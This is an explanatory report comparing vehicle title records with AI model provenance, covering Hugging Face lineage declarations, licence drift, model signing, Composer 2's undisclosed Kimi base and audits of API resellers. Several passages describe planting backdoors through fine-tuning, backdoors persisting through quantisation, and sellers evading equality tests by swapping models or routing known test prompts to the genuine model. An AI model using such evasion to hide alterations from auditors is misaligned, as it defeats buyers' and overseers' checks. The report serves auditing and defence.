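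A transfer must not remove an existing brand. Washing the titles of the Katrina cars depended on buyers and officials seeing only the latest title. NMVTIS now keeps every reported brand even if a later state omits it from the title, so washing works best on buyers who check only the title. Total-loss reports are less protected because they appear in the database but do not carry over to a Virginia title.

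The people who apply and read the brands need to share definitions. Virginia changed its own in July 2017. Until then the state used repair estimates to decide which wrecks were "nonrepairable", meaning fit only for parts and scrap, and afterwards it let insurers and owners decide. The results for the financial years on either side of the change were very different:

| Year to June | Salvage (may be rebuilt) | Nonrepairable | Nonrepairable share |
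|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 31,053 | 29,469 | 49% |
| 2018 | 61,890 | 6,457 | 9% |

The total rose by only 13%, so a sudden change in the condition of Virginia's wrecks is an unlikely explanation. LKQ believes that cars that would once have been used for parts may now return to the road. The department says the old method was imprecise and led to the scrapping of cars that were safe to repair. Either way, a buyer who sees "salvage" on a certificate needs to know the year to understand what the word means.

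Britain comes closer to a common vocabulary, because insurers there use a national code with four categories. A Category A car must be crushed whole, while a Category B car may supply parts but its body must be crushed. Category S means repairable structural damage, and Category N means repairable non-structural damage. A buyer can learn more from these labels than from "total loss", but a damaged car will not normally get one if its owner never makes a claim.

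Finally, buyers need a cheap way to look up the record, because they cannot count on the seller to disclose it. Virginia requires a seller to disclose that a car is rebuilt, but its salvage law has no similar rule for an insurer's total-loss decision. Some dealers do not know about the decision and sell the car at full value. A report costing a few dollars can reveal it before the sale, but some buyers never order one.

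## Hugging Face and signed manifests: recording how a model was modified

On Hugging Face, the uploader writes most of a model's record alone, whereas state officials, insurers and salvage yards all add to a car's record in the United States. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026, and describes the record of who fine-tuned whose model as "almost entirely on the honor system".

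### What Hugging Face records

A repository is an online folder that holds a model's weights, its settings and a text file called the model card. The card should explain the model's purpose and limitations, and how its maker trained and tested it. It begins with labelled fields for software to read, including the licence, the training datasets and the base model (a merge can list several). According to Hugging Face's documentation, the site infers whether a model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy, but the uploader can also specify this by hand.

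Hugging Face does not check whether a model's weights match the parent model named on its card. Uploaders can also leave the parent field blank or publish no card, and Hugging Face's course for developers states that cards are not required. Cisco, which has released a tool for tracing models, warns that an uploader can describe a modified copy of someone else's model as "trained from scratch".

| Record | Who supplies it | What it establishes |
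|---|---|---|
| Base model | The uploader | That the uploader named this parent |
| Relation type | Hugging Face infers it, or the uploader sets it | The likely kind of change, if the named parent is right |
| Card text, licence and datasets | The uploader, sometimes through training software | What the uploader chose to disclose |
| File hashes | Hugging Face calculates them | Whether a downloaded file matches the stored one |
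| Commit history | The site logs each change | What changed in the repository after the first upload |

The hashes and the commit history are harder to fake than the rest, but they cover less than a buyer might expect. If a seller fine-tunes a model ten times before uploading it, the commit history has only one entry. The history is most useful for identifying versions. The owner of a parent model can replace its weights without renaming the repository, so the course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) say that anyone publishing an adapter should give the exact revision of its base model.

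### Family trees built from declarations

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from these declarations. They collected the structured fields of 1.86 million models, then downloaded the cards one by one. When a field listed a parent, they linked that parent to the derivative. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations long.

The method cannot detect a relationship that nobody declared. Suppose model B derives from A, C from B, and D from C. If C's uploader leaves the base-model field blank, the tree splits into two families that look unrelated, one with A and B and the other with C and D. If D's uploader names the famous ancestor A instead of C, D looks like A's direct child, and its recorded history omits the changes made in B and C.

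Both mistakes seem to be common. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about their origins. Based on a manual reading of 500 cards, it estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent. At most about one model in five therefore had a card that named its direct parent. The analysis is two years old and covered the text of the cards, so the proportion for the structured field may differ.

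Published figures on missing documentation also conflict. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models have no card, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. The difference may come from counting uninformative cards as missing, since the 2024 analysis found no card for about 36% of models and reached 60% only by adding those with uninformative cards. The 67% figure is probably better for estimating how many models have cards, and the 60% figure for estimating how many lack useful information about their parents.

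Models in the family trees almost always have cards, largely because the study traces parentage through the base-model field, which is part of the card. Its findings about documentation therefore describe the better-documented part of Hugging Face and leave out anyone who completely concealed a model's parent.

### How licences and documentation change down the line

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. They could arrange the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Several of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama licences were near the start of this order, and more permissive licences came later.

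When a derivative of a Gemma-licensed model changed licence, for example, it most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have few conditions. Yet the Gemma licence required anyone distributing a derivative to include Google's terms, which restricted some uses. Other derivatives went from a licence that forbids commercial use to MIT, which allows people to sell copies. A later abstract of the study describes the drift as "often in violation" of the parent's terms. Some changes may be legitimate, such as when the same company owns both models.

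The researchers suggest that demand for open models outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness would also produce the same pattern. Hugging Face offers uploaders a menu of common licences, and someone in a hurry may pick a familiar one without reading the parent model's licence. In either case, someone who buys a model two generations later sees "MIT" and has no reason to suspect a restriction.

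Licence restrictions also get lost when developers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the transitions from a model to an application, the developer removed restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence. This resembles title washing, because the restriction disappears when a new party fills in a new form. The study also produced a prototype checker with almost 200 licence clauses, which could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. But using such a checker requires knowing which model the application came from.

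Documentation also shrinks from parent to child. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the parent's card was on average about twice as long, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Training software can copy the base model's name and the training settings more reliably than a person writing from memory, so automation is not necessarily a bad sign, but it cannot fill in where the training data came from or why someone chose it.

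These figures give an obscure upload the same weight as a famous model. Longpre and colleagues weighted models by downloads, counting at most one download of each model per user per day. Because Hugging Face's own fields were often incomplete, they paid trained annotators to document 2,875 of the most popular models.

| Share of downloads going to | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
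| Models with undisclosed training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Models with no documented licence | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |
| Quantised models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

People downloaded different kinds of model over time, so the rise in undisclosed data does not prove that individual developers became more secretive. Small models for classifying and indexing text fell from 75% of downloads in the first period to 23% in the last. The effect on a buyer is the same either way, because more downloads now go to models that someone compressed after the original developer had finished, and fewer come with enough information to reconstruct how the model was modified.

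Missing parent links also affected this study. The researchers credited each model's downloads to its original developer by following the listed parents back to the earliest one. If a repackager listed no parent, the downloads stayed credited to the repackager.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same code. If a buyer's file has the same hash as the developer's original, the buyer has an exact copy.

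Hashes do not measure similarity. If fine-tuning changes a model's weights by 0.1%, the new hash is no more like the parent's than an unrelated model's hash would be. A hash also does not identify who made the file. An attacker who can replace a file on a website may be able to replace the hash listed beside it.

A digital signature adds the maker's identity. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signer's software lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the list, called a manifest. The buyer's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.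 The manifest can cover settings files as well as weights, so the check can detect a change made only to the settings.

A signature's strength depends on how the buyer connects the key to a person or company. The format accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves, which prove little unless the buyer can confirm the key some other way. It also works with Sigstore, a free signing service. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the signer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, so a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

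*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes signed claims about a file's contents, the process and inputs that produced it, and its properties, such as a test score. A signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI proposes that buyers stop trusting anyone they catch making a false claim. That may work with a large company, but an anonymous uploader can open another account.

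Signatures also do little against someone who wants to hide a model's origin. CoSAI argues that if a developer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that developer's work. But a reseller can still easily pass off the developer's model as its own. The signature is in a separate file, so the reseller can delete it, rename the model and sign it again. The new signature is valid and correctly identifies the reseller as the signer.

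Adoption has begun, mainly at the companies that helped to write the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically when people upload them. Maruseac announced the first stable release of the signing software in 2025, but the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still classes it as "alpha".

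The original specification left space for extra fields but did not yet support them. Its developers planned to add details such as training data sources later. An ordinary OMS signature therefore covers the model's current files but not its history.

### Ingredient lists and signed histories

A bill of materials lists what went into a model. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, come from software security. SPDX is an international standard with profiles for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has a version called ML-BOM. Both can record a model's parents, datasets and licences in a form that programs can read.

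*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, November 2026) demonstrated one use for such a list. A computer cluster blocked a model with a valid signature because the licence in its bill of materials broke the cluster's rules. This check depends on the licence being recorded correctly. If an earlier uploader had changed a non-commercial licence to MIT, the check would not have blocked the model.

Software can generate a bill of materials from a Hugging Face page in seconds, but it cannot recover facts that the uploader left out. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports leaving missing fields empty in the documents generated for the study, so that gaps in the original records would show. Sharif, who has drafted a proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX provides cryptographic proof of the lineage it describes.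 A signature on the document would identify its author and reveal later changes, but it would not correct a false claim about the parent model.

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. Ideally, the system that makes the file produces the attestation automatically. Ordinary software used attestations before AI models did. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes computer vision software. The attackers first got malicious code into releases through the project's own automated build process, and those releases carried valid attestations. They later uploaded more malicious releases with a stolen access token, and these had no attestations. The attestations did not stop the attack, but investigators could use them to tell the two batches apart. They could not have done this with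 a simple signature from the download site, which would have been the same for both.

For model training, an attestation would name the starting weights, the dataset, the program and the resulting file. It is stronger if secure hardware signs a record of which program ran on which inputs, because the owner then cannot simply type in different details. Sharif proposes a full chain of attestations from the training data to each answer the model gives, with each one referring to the one before. This proposal is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard. CoSAI places complete provenance of this kind at the highest of its three maturity levels, above linked signatures and basic file protection.

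Even perfect attestation would only identify the training data. Someone would still have to read the examples and spot the doctored ones, as with Khilar's capital-city model.

### A record for a model with two parents

Suppose Ana merges models A and B, both fine-tunes of the same base. Ben fine-tunes the result on customer-service conversations, and Chloe quantises Ben's model and sells it. The table follows one weight through these steps. The hashes are invented and shortened.

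| File | One weight | File's hash | Parent hashes in its record | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.12 | 91c4 | Not shown | Company A |
| Model B | 0.20 | e07b | Not shown | Company B |
| Ana's merge | 0.16 | 5d2a | 91c4 and e07b | Ana |
| Ben's fine-tune | 0.163 | c8f1 | 5d2a | Ben |
| Chloe's quantised copy | 16, read as 0.16 | 3be9 | c8f1 | Chloe |

The hash changes at every step. Chloe's rounding returns this weight to its value in Ana's merge, but her file still has a new hash because its format and many of its other numbers are different. Company A's signature matches neither Ana's file nor Chloe's. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model again after every modification and carrying forward the verified information about the previous model.

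A useful record names the parent models and describes how they were modified. Ana should state the merging method and the proportions. Ben should identify his dataset by its hash and give the training settings, and Chloe should specify the quantisation method, the software version and any data she used to guide the rounding. Each of them must also include the hash of each parent in the part they sign. A buyer can then check Chloe's signature on her file, look up the file with hash c8f1, check Ben's signature on it, and continue back to A and B.

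If Ben does not sign his record, Chloe's signature still shows that she claims to have started from c8f1, and Ana's still shows that she claims to have made 5d2a from A and B. But only an unsigned note connects c8f1 to 5d2a, and anyone who handled it could have rewritten it. Ben may have started from some other model, or a middleman may have fine-tuned the model again and deleted the evidence. Chloe's and Ana's signatures would be valid in either case, so the buyer can no longer be sure that A and B are ancestors of the model or that their licences apply to it.

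Even if Ben signs the record, he could train the model on a second, doctored dataset and list only the first. A buyer who doubts the record can try to repeat the steps. Ana's merge is simple arithmetic, so anyone with A, B and her exact method should be able to reproduce it. Ben's fine-tune is much harder to reproduce, because the result depends on his data, the order of the examples, random choices made by the software and small rounding differences between computers. Fine-tuning is also the step in which someone can most easily plant a new behaviour.

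### Can a buyer reproduce a quantised file?

Chloe's step seems easy to check, since rounding involves no training. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could check such a step. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Of these, 198 contained suitable files.

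The researchers looked for everything needed to recreate each file exactly: the original weights, the software version, any data used to guide the rounding, and the settings used to build the quantisation program. The weights and guiding data were obtainable in principle for 148 of the 198. Nineteen cards named the software release. None recorded the build settings in full, so no file met the researchers' standard.

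The files can sometimes still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher. The information on the cards was enough to recreate one file. After they supplied two missing details, they matched seven on a computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five on one with an Arm processor.

One missing detail was which parts of the model the publisher had kept at higher precision. The publisher had varied the recipe that the label on the card, "Q4_K_M", suggests. The other was a setting that affects rounding inside the quantisation program. When a program calculates a × b + c, it may round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once at the end. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4 becomes 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 if the product is rounded first, but 1.44 − 1.4 = 0.04 if rounding happens only at the end. Such small differences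 can lead the program to choose another step size for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

Two honest people can therefore quantise the same model and get files with different hashes. A buyer who finds a mismatch cannot tell whether the seller tampered with the model or used a different computer. Fixing the rounding setting removed the mismatch between the machines in the main test. It worsened the model's score at predicting text by only 0.06%, which was within the margin of error, so publishers should be able to keep better records with little loss of quality.

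Publishers often run sample text through a model to find out which weights matter most, then round those more carefully. This guiding data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai used the same text, but none of their 186 sets of values exactly matched the publisher's. The values typically differed by about 0.006%, yet using Liu and Tsai's changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. A publisher therefore has to release the original values and include their hash in the signed record.

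Even a perfect match would verify only the final step. If Ben had put a backdoor in the full-precision model, it would carry over even if Chloe quantised the model honestly, and a buyer who repeated her work would get the same backdoored file. Chloe's signature alone would prove even less, because she could also sign a file she had tampered with.

### What EU law requires of someone who modifies a model

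The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to qualifying open-source models unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

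Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it adds details of its own changes and data to the existing documentation.

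Very few fine-tunes come close to this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. If the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone retraining the whole model would need about 5 trillion to reach one third. A substantial customer-service fine-tune on 100 million tokens would use one fifty-thousandth as many. Ben would not become a provider under this test, and neither would someone who planted a backdoor with a few thousand examples.

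The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would qualify at first, and expected more to qualify as people used more computing power to adapt models. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission can revise them. The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. Enforcement makes the documentation of large models more dependable, but it does not create a record of the many small changes a model may go through before it reaches a buyer.

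A threshold based on computing power is a reasonable way to spare small developers paperwork, but a poor guide to whether a later owner needs to know about a change. Virginia's salvage rules leave a similar gap by exempting older and cheaper cars, though those cars may at least have an insurer's report.

### How model records compare with car records

Models have no permanent identifier like a car's VIN. A hash identifies one exact file, so it is good for catching resellers who change only the name, but changing a single weight changes the hash. A chain of signed parent hashes can track a model through modifications if everyone who modifies it cooperates. Researchers can also compare weights for signs of shared ancestry, which doesn't require cooperation.

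On Hugging Face, the uploader of a derivative model starts a new model card and decides what to carry over from the parent's, whereas a car's title brands stay in the national database after a transfer. Sigstore's public log preserves evidence that someone signed the parent, but it cannot link that entry to an altered copy if the copy's uploader does not mention the parent. Buyers could refuse any model with a gap in its provenance chain, but at present this would exclude most available models, including many harmless ones whose makers never thought to sign them.

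Shared definitions are more advanced. Hugging Face uses the same names for its four relation types across millions of models, and SPDX and CycloneDX give software a common structure for more detailed records. However, "fine-tune" covers everything from teaching a model a writing style to removing its refusals, so it tells a buyer only that someone trained the model further. "Flood" on a car's record is more specific because it tells the buyer what kind of damage to look for. Looking up a model's record, where one exists, is cheaper than looking up a car's because Hugging Face model cards are free to read.

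The largest difference is that nobody plays the part of the insurer. Ana, Ben and Chloe each report on their own work, and each may have a reason to leave something out. Sites that host models are the most obvious candidates for an independent role, since they often hold both the parent and the derivative. CoSAI suggests they could check signatures when people upload models, reject files missing from the manifest, and add their own signed findings. A site could also compare a derivative's weights with those of its declared parent before displaying the link between them.

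## Composer 2 and API resellers: when the buyer cannot see which model is inside

A signed manifest helps only someone who has the model's files. Customers who use a model inside a product or through an API never receive the files, so they have nothing to hash. They have the name the seller gives the model and the answers it produces.

### How Composer 2's base model came to light

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, introduced its first in-house model, Composer, in October 2025. Simon Willison, a developer who blogs about AI, noticed that Anysphere had not said in the announcement whether the model had started from someone else's weights. A Cursor researcher was evasive when people asked.

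Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post listed prices and test scores but did not name the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer known as Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request. One request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the identifier, "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch.

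Cursor had chosen this label and could have changed it at any time, so the label alone would not have proved much. The discovery also depended on an oversight, since Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon did the same for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, settled the matter within hours by confirming the Kimi connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" to have left Kimi out of the post. Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation, and that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. All of this was public by 23 March.

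Cursor has been more open since. Its technical report, published the same month, names Kimi K2.5. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. In May, Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the new model started from the same Kimi checkpoint. The extra training data remained undisclosed, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* points out.

Cursor's later models may not be built on another company's model. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, after SpaceX had acquired Anysphere. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, describes a joint model released in July. Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), so anyone looking up the tool's history now needs to know both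 names.

### Did the licence require Cursor to name Kimi?

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. A product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The newsletter Natural 20 reported that Cursor had annualised revenue of $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold.

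Read on its own, the attribution requirement seems to cover Cursor. It applies to derivatives, so further training does not remove it. VentureBeat concluded that Cursor may not have met it originally.

But a copyright owner can offer a customer different terms from the public ones. If the partnership through Fireworks did not require Cursor to display Kimi's name, Cursor broke no obligation by leaving it out. Moonshot, the party that could have complained, called the arrangement authorised, which supports this reading. However, it made that statement after the story broke and did not set out the terms. A breach looks unlikely, but confirming that would require seeing the contract.

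The legal answer matters less to Cursor's customers than it seems. An attribution clause protects the underlying model's developer, who can waive it without asking the product's users, so buyers cannot rely on it to learn which model a product is built on.

### What "a quarter of the compute" shows

Robinson said that roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. That is about nine times the European Commission's indicative threshold for treating a modified model as a new one, so it would be unfair to call Composer 2 a renamed copy.

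According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task several times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. This stage could change every weight. It also taught the model to summarise its own work when its context window was nearly full, so that it could continue long tasks.

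But the share of compute does not measure how much of Kimi's behaviour remained. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts, which does not itself change the weights. Cursor's training also concentrated on programming, so few of its examples would have counteracted any odd habit Kimi had when discussing medicine or Chinese politics. During reinforcement learning, Cursor used a common penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model, which may help preserve older behaviour.

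Planting a behaviour doesn't require much compute. Khilar's capital-city backdoor changed a model's weights by about a thousandth of their overall size. A small early contribution can matter as much as a large later one if the later training doesn't change it.

None of this suggests that Kimi K2.5 contained anything harmful. Cursor chose it after testing how well it knew code, kept track of changing information, and predicted Cursor's own code. These were sensible tests for a programming model, but they would not reveal a hidden trigger. Customers who wanted to look for inherited behaviour needed to know that Kimi was the parent so that they could ask both models the same questions and check Composer 2 for faults that others found in Kimi.

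### Comparing two sets of answers

Cursor sold Composer 2 under its own name without naming the parent model. API resellers instead offer access to a well-known model by name. The buyer has to trust that this model is the one answering, although the reseller could save money by running a cheaper one.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The buyer first needs a trustworthy reference, which can be their own copy of an open-weight model or the original developer's API. They send the same prompts to the reference and the seller, using the same settings, and collect several answers to each prompt because models choose words partly at random. They then test whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution, meaning one set of probabilities over all possible answers.

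Suppose the prompt asks for a three-word weather forecast, and the buyer collects three answers from each source:

| Reference | Seller |
|---|---|
| warm and dry | warm but wet |
| warm and wet | mild but wet |
| cold and dry | warm but dry |

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same word. For example, "warm and dry" and "warm and wet" match at two. The average similarity is 1.67 for pairs of reference answers and for pairs of seller answers. For the nine pairs with one answer from each source, it is 0.89. The test adds the two within-source averages and subtracts twice the between-source average, which gives 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 0.89 = 1.56. If both sources had the same distribution, the result would tend towards zero.

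A gap can also arise by chance. To find out how easily, the buyer divides the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way. Two of the ten divisions, including the real one, give a gap of 1.56 or more, so a gap this large would appear about 20% of the time even if the seller were honest. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the buyer has no grounds for an accusation and needs more answers.

Gao and colleagues ran the test on 250 answers per source, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, it detected when they had quantised or watermarked a model (altered it to leave a hidden statistical pattern in the text) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. The test could detect fine-tuning even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia, so training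 on one subject had measurably changed answers on another.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one company. Eleven, from five of the nine companies, gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity's answers were also unusually similar to one another, which a different randomness setting could cause without any change to the weights. Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

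### Why quantisation and hidden instructions blur the result

A quantised copy has slightly different weights, so its word choices differ slightly. If the original model begins its forecast with "warm" 60% of the time and the quantised copy does so 58% of the time, a buyer who counted only this word would need about 9,500 answers from each model for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If a substitute model chose "warm" 20% of the time, about 20 answers from each would be enough. Real tests combine evidence from many words and need far fewer answers, but small changes remain much harder to detect than large ones.

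Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit copies. Even with 10,000 training samples from each version, accuracy stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with a similar setup on text from entirely different models. Ordinary test scores were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

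The two papers disagree about how well equality tests detect 8-bit copies. Gao and colleagues found that the test detected them well and was weak mainly against 16-bit copies. Cai and colleagues found that it detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. This difference may be partly due to method. Cai and colleagues shuffled the answers to estimate how much they would differ by chance, which Gao and colleagues warn can make the test less sensitive than drawing fresh samples from the reference model.

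A hidden instruction can cause the opposite mistake. If an honest reseller runs the right model but tells it to avoid sounding optimistic, the share of forecasts beginning with "warm" might fall from 60% to 20%. The test would then show a far larger difference than it would for the quantised copy, so the size of the gap doesn't reveal its cause. Buyers who tolerate large gaps to allow for hidden instructions will miss quantised copies, but rejecting every small gap will lead them to accuse some honest sellers.

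A buyer cannot reliably identify a model by asking its name. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often, though some still contradicted the instruction.

A dishonest seller can also use the substitute for only some requests. If it answers one request in five, the difference between the two sets of probabilities shrinks to a fifth. The test statistic is based on the square of this difference, so it falls to a twenty-fifth, and the buyer needs roughly 25 times as many answers. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, detection fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy. A seller might also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

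### The shadow API market

OpenAI, Google and other developers do not offer their models in every country, and some researchers find the official prices too high. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the unofficial sellers, or "shadow APIs", that meet this demand. These sellers use their own accounts or credits to provide access in restricted regions, and do not disclose where they send customers' requests.

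The researchers searched papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 whose published code used a language-model API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they eventually identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time of writing.

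Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues examined eight models from each of three popular sellers, labelled A, E and H. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a set of prompts and finds the closest match in a database of known models. They also ran Gao and colleagues' equality test with up to four sets of questions per model. The counts below are totals of their results.

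| Seller | Fingerprint matched another model | Equality tests that found a difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 19 of 22 |
| E | 2 of 8 | 7 of 22 |
| H | 4 of 8 | 14 of 22 |

Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (46%) matched the wrong model. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the fingerprint had low error rates on test endpoints that the researchers set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the claimed model and missed 5% of those serving a substitute. The equality test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%.

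Still, the 46% figure does not measure fraud. Six of the eleven matched a weaker model, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini. The other five matched a close relative of the claimed model, in one case GPT-5 in place of the cheaper GPT-5-mini. A seller has little reason to make that swap, so the fingerprint may have failed to distinguish the two.

The most striking matches are doubtful too. Sellers A and E's "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but its scores on competition mathematics were only 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official GPT-5. A nine-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to do that well. The fingerprint always returns the nearest entry in its database, so the sellers may have used a model missing from the database, or GPT-5 with unusual settings. The evidence that their services differed from the official GPT-5 is much stronger than the evidence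 about which model they were running.

All three sellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but cut-off answers or altered prompts could also have caused the drop. The three results were nearly identical, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier, but performance data cannot show what that cause is.

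Price did not predict the drop in accuracy across the 24 endpoints, though this is a small sample. The detailed findings also cover only three of the 17 sellers during one four-month period, and a seller can switch models after passing a check. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating short checks throughout a project and publishing the exact web address used.

### Stronger checks and their limits

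Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each word, which is a more sensitive signal than the word alone. But Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities varied slightly between computers and software versions even when the weights were identical, and several large providers did not offer them at all. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs probabilities only from the buyer's own reference copy, so it works best for open-weight models. The test ranks the seller's output against what the reference would be likely to produce. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

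*AgentProv* (2026) applies the equality test to a model's choice of tools, such as whether it searches the web or runs a program. When there are few tools to choose from, exact matches are common, and the buyer can compare how often each model picks each tool. A hidden instruction about tools could still change the result.

If the seller cooperates, secure hardware can provide direct evidence by signing a record of the program and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once, so the slowdown need not be a serious obstacle. The buyer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and know the hash of the genuine weights.

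An equality test would not have identified Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2's parent. Cursor had trained the model so heavily that its answers would almost certainly have differed from Kimi K2.5's, and an unrelated model's answers can differ too. Comparing weights would be a better way to look for shared ancestry, but Cursor's customers did not have Composer 2's weights.

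## Solar Open and Nemotron: inferring a model's ancestors from its weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can look for the model's ancestors without the company's help. Their public conclusions can be wrong, as they were in South Korea in January 2026.

### The accusation against Upstage

South Korea's government was backing five teams to build AI models that did not depend on foreign ones, and it planned to drop one team after a first evaluation that month. According to KoreaTechDesk, a model counted as "from scratch" only if its training had started from random weights and the team could trace the whole process. One team was the start-up Upstage, with its model Solar Open 100B.

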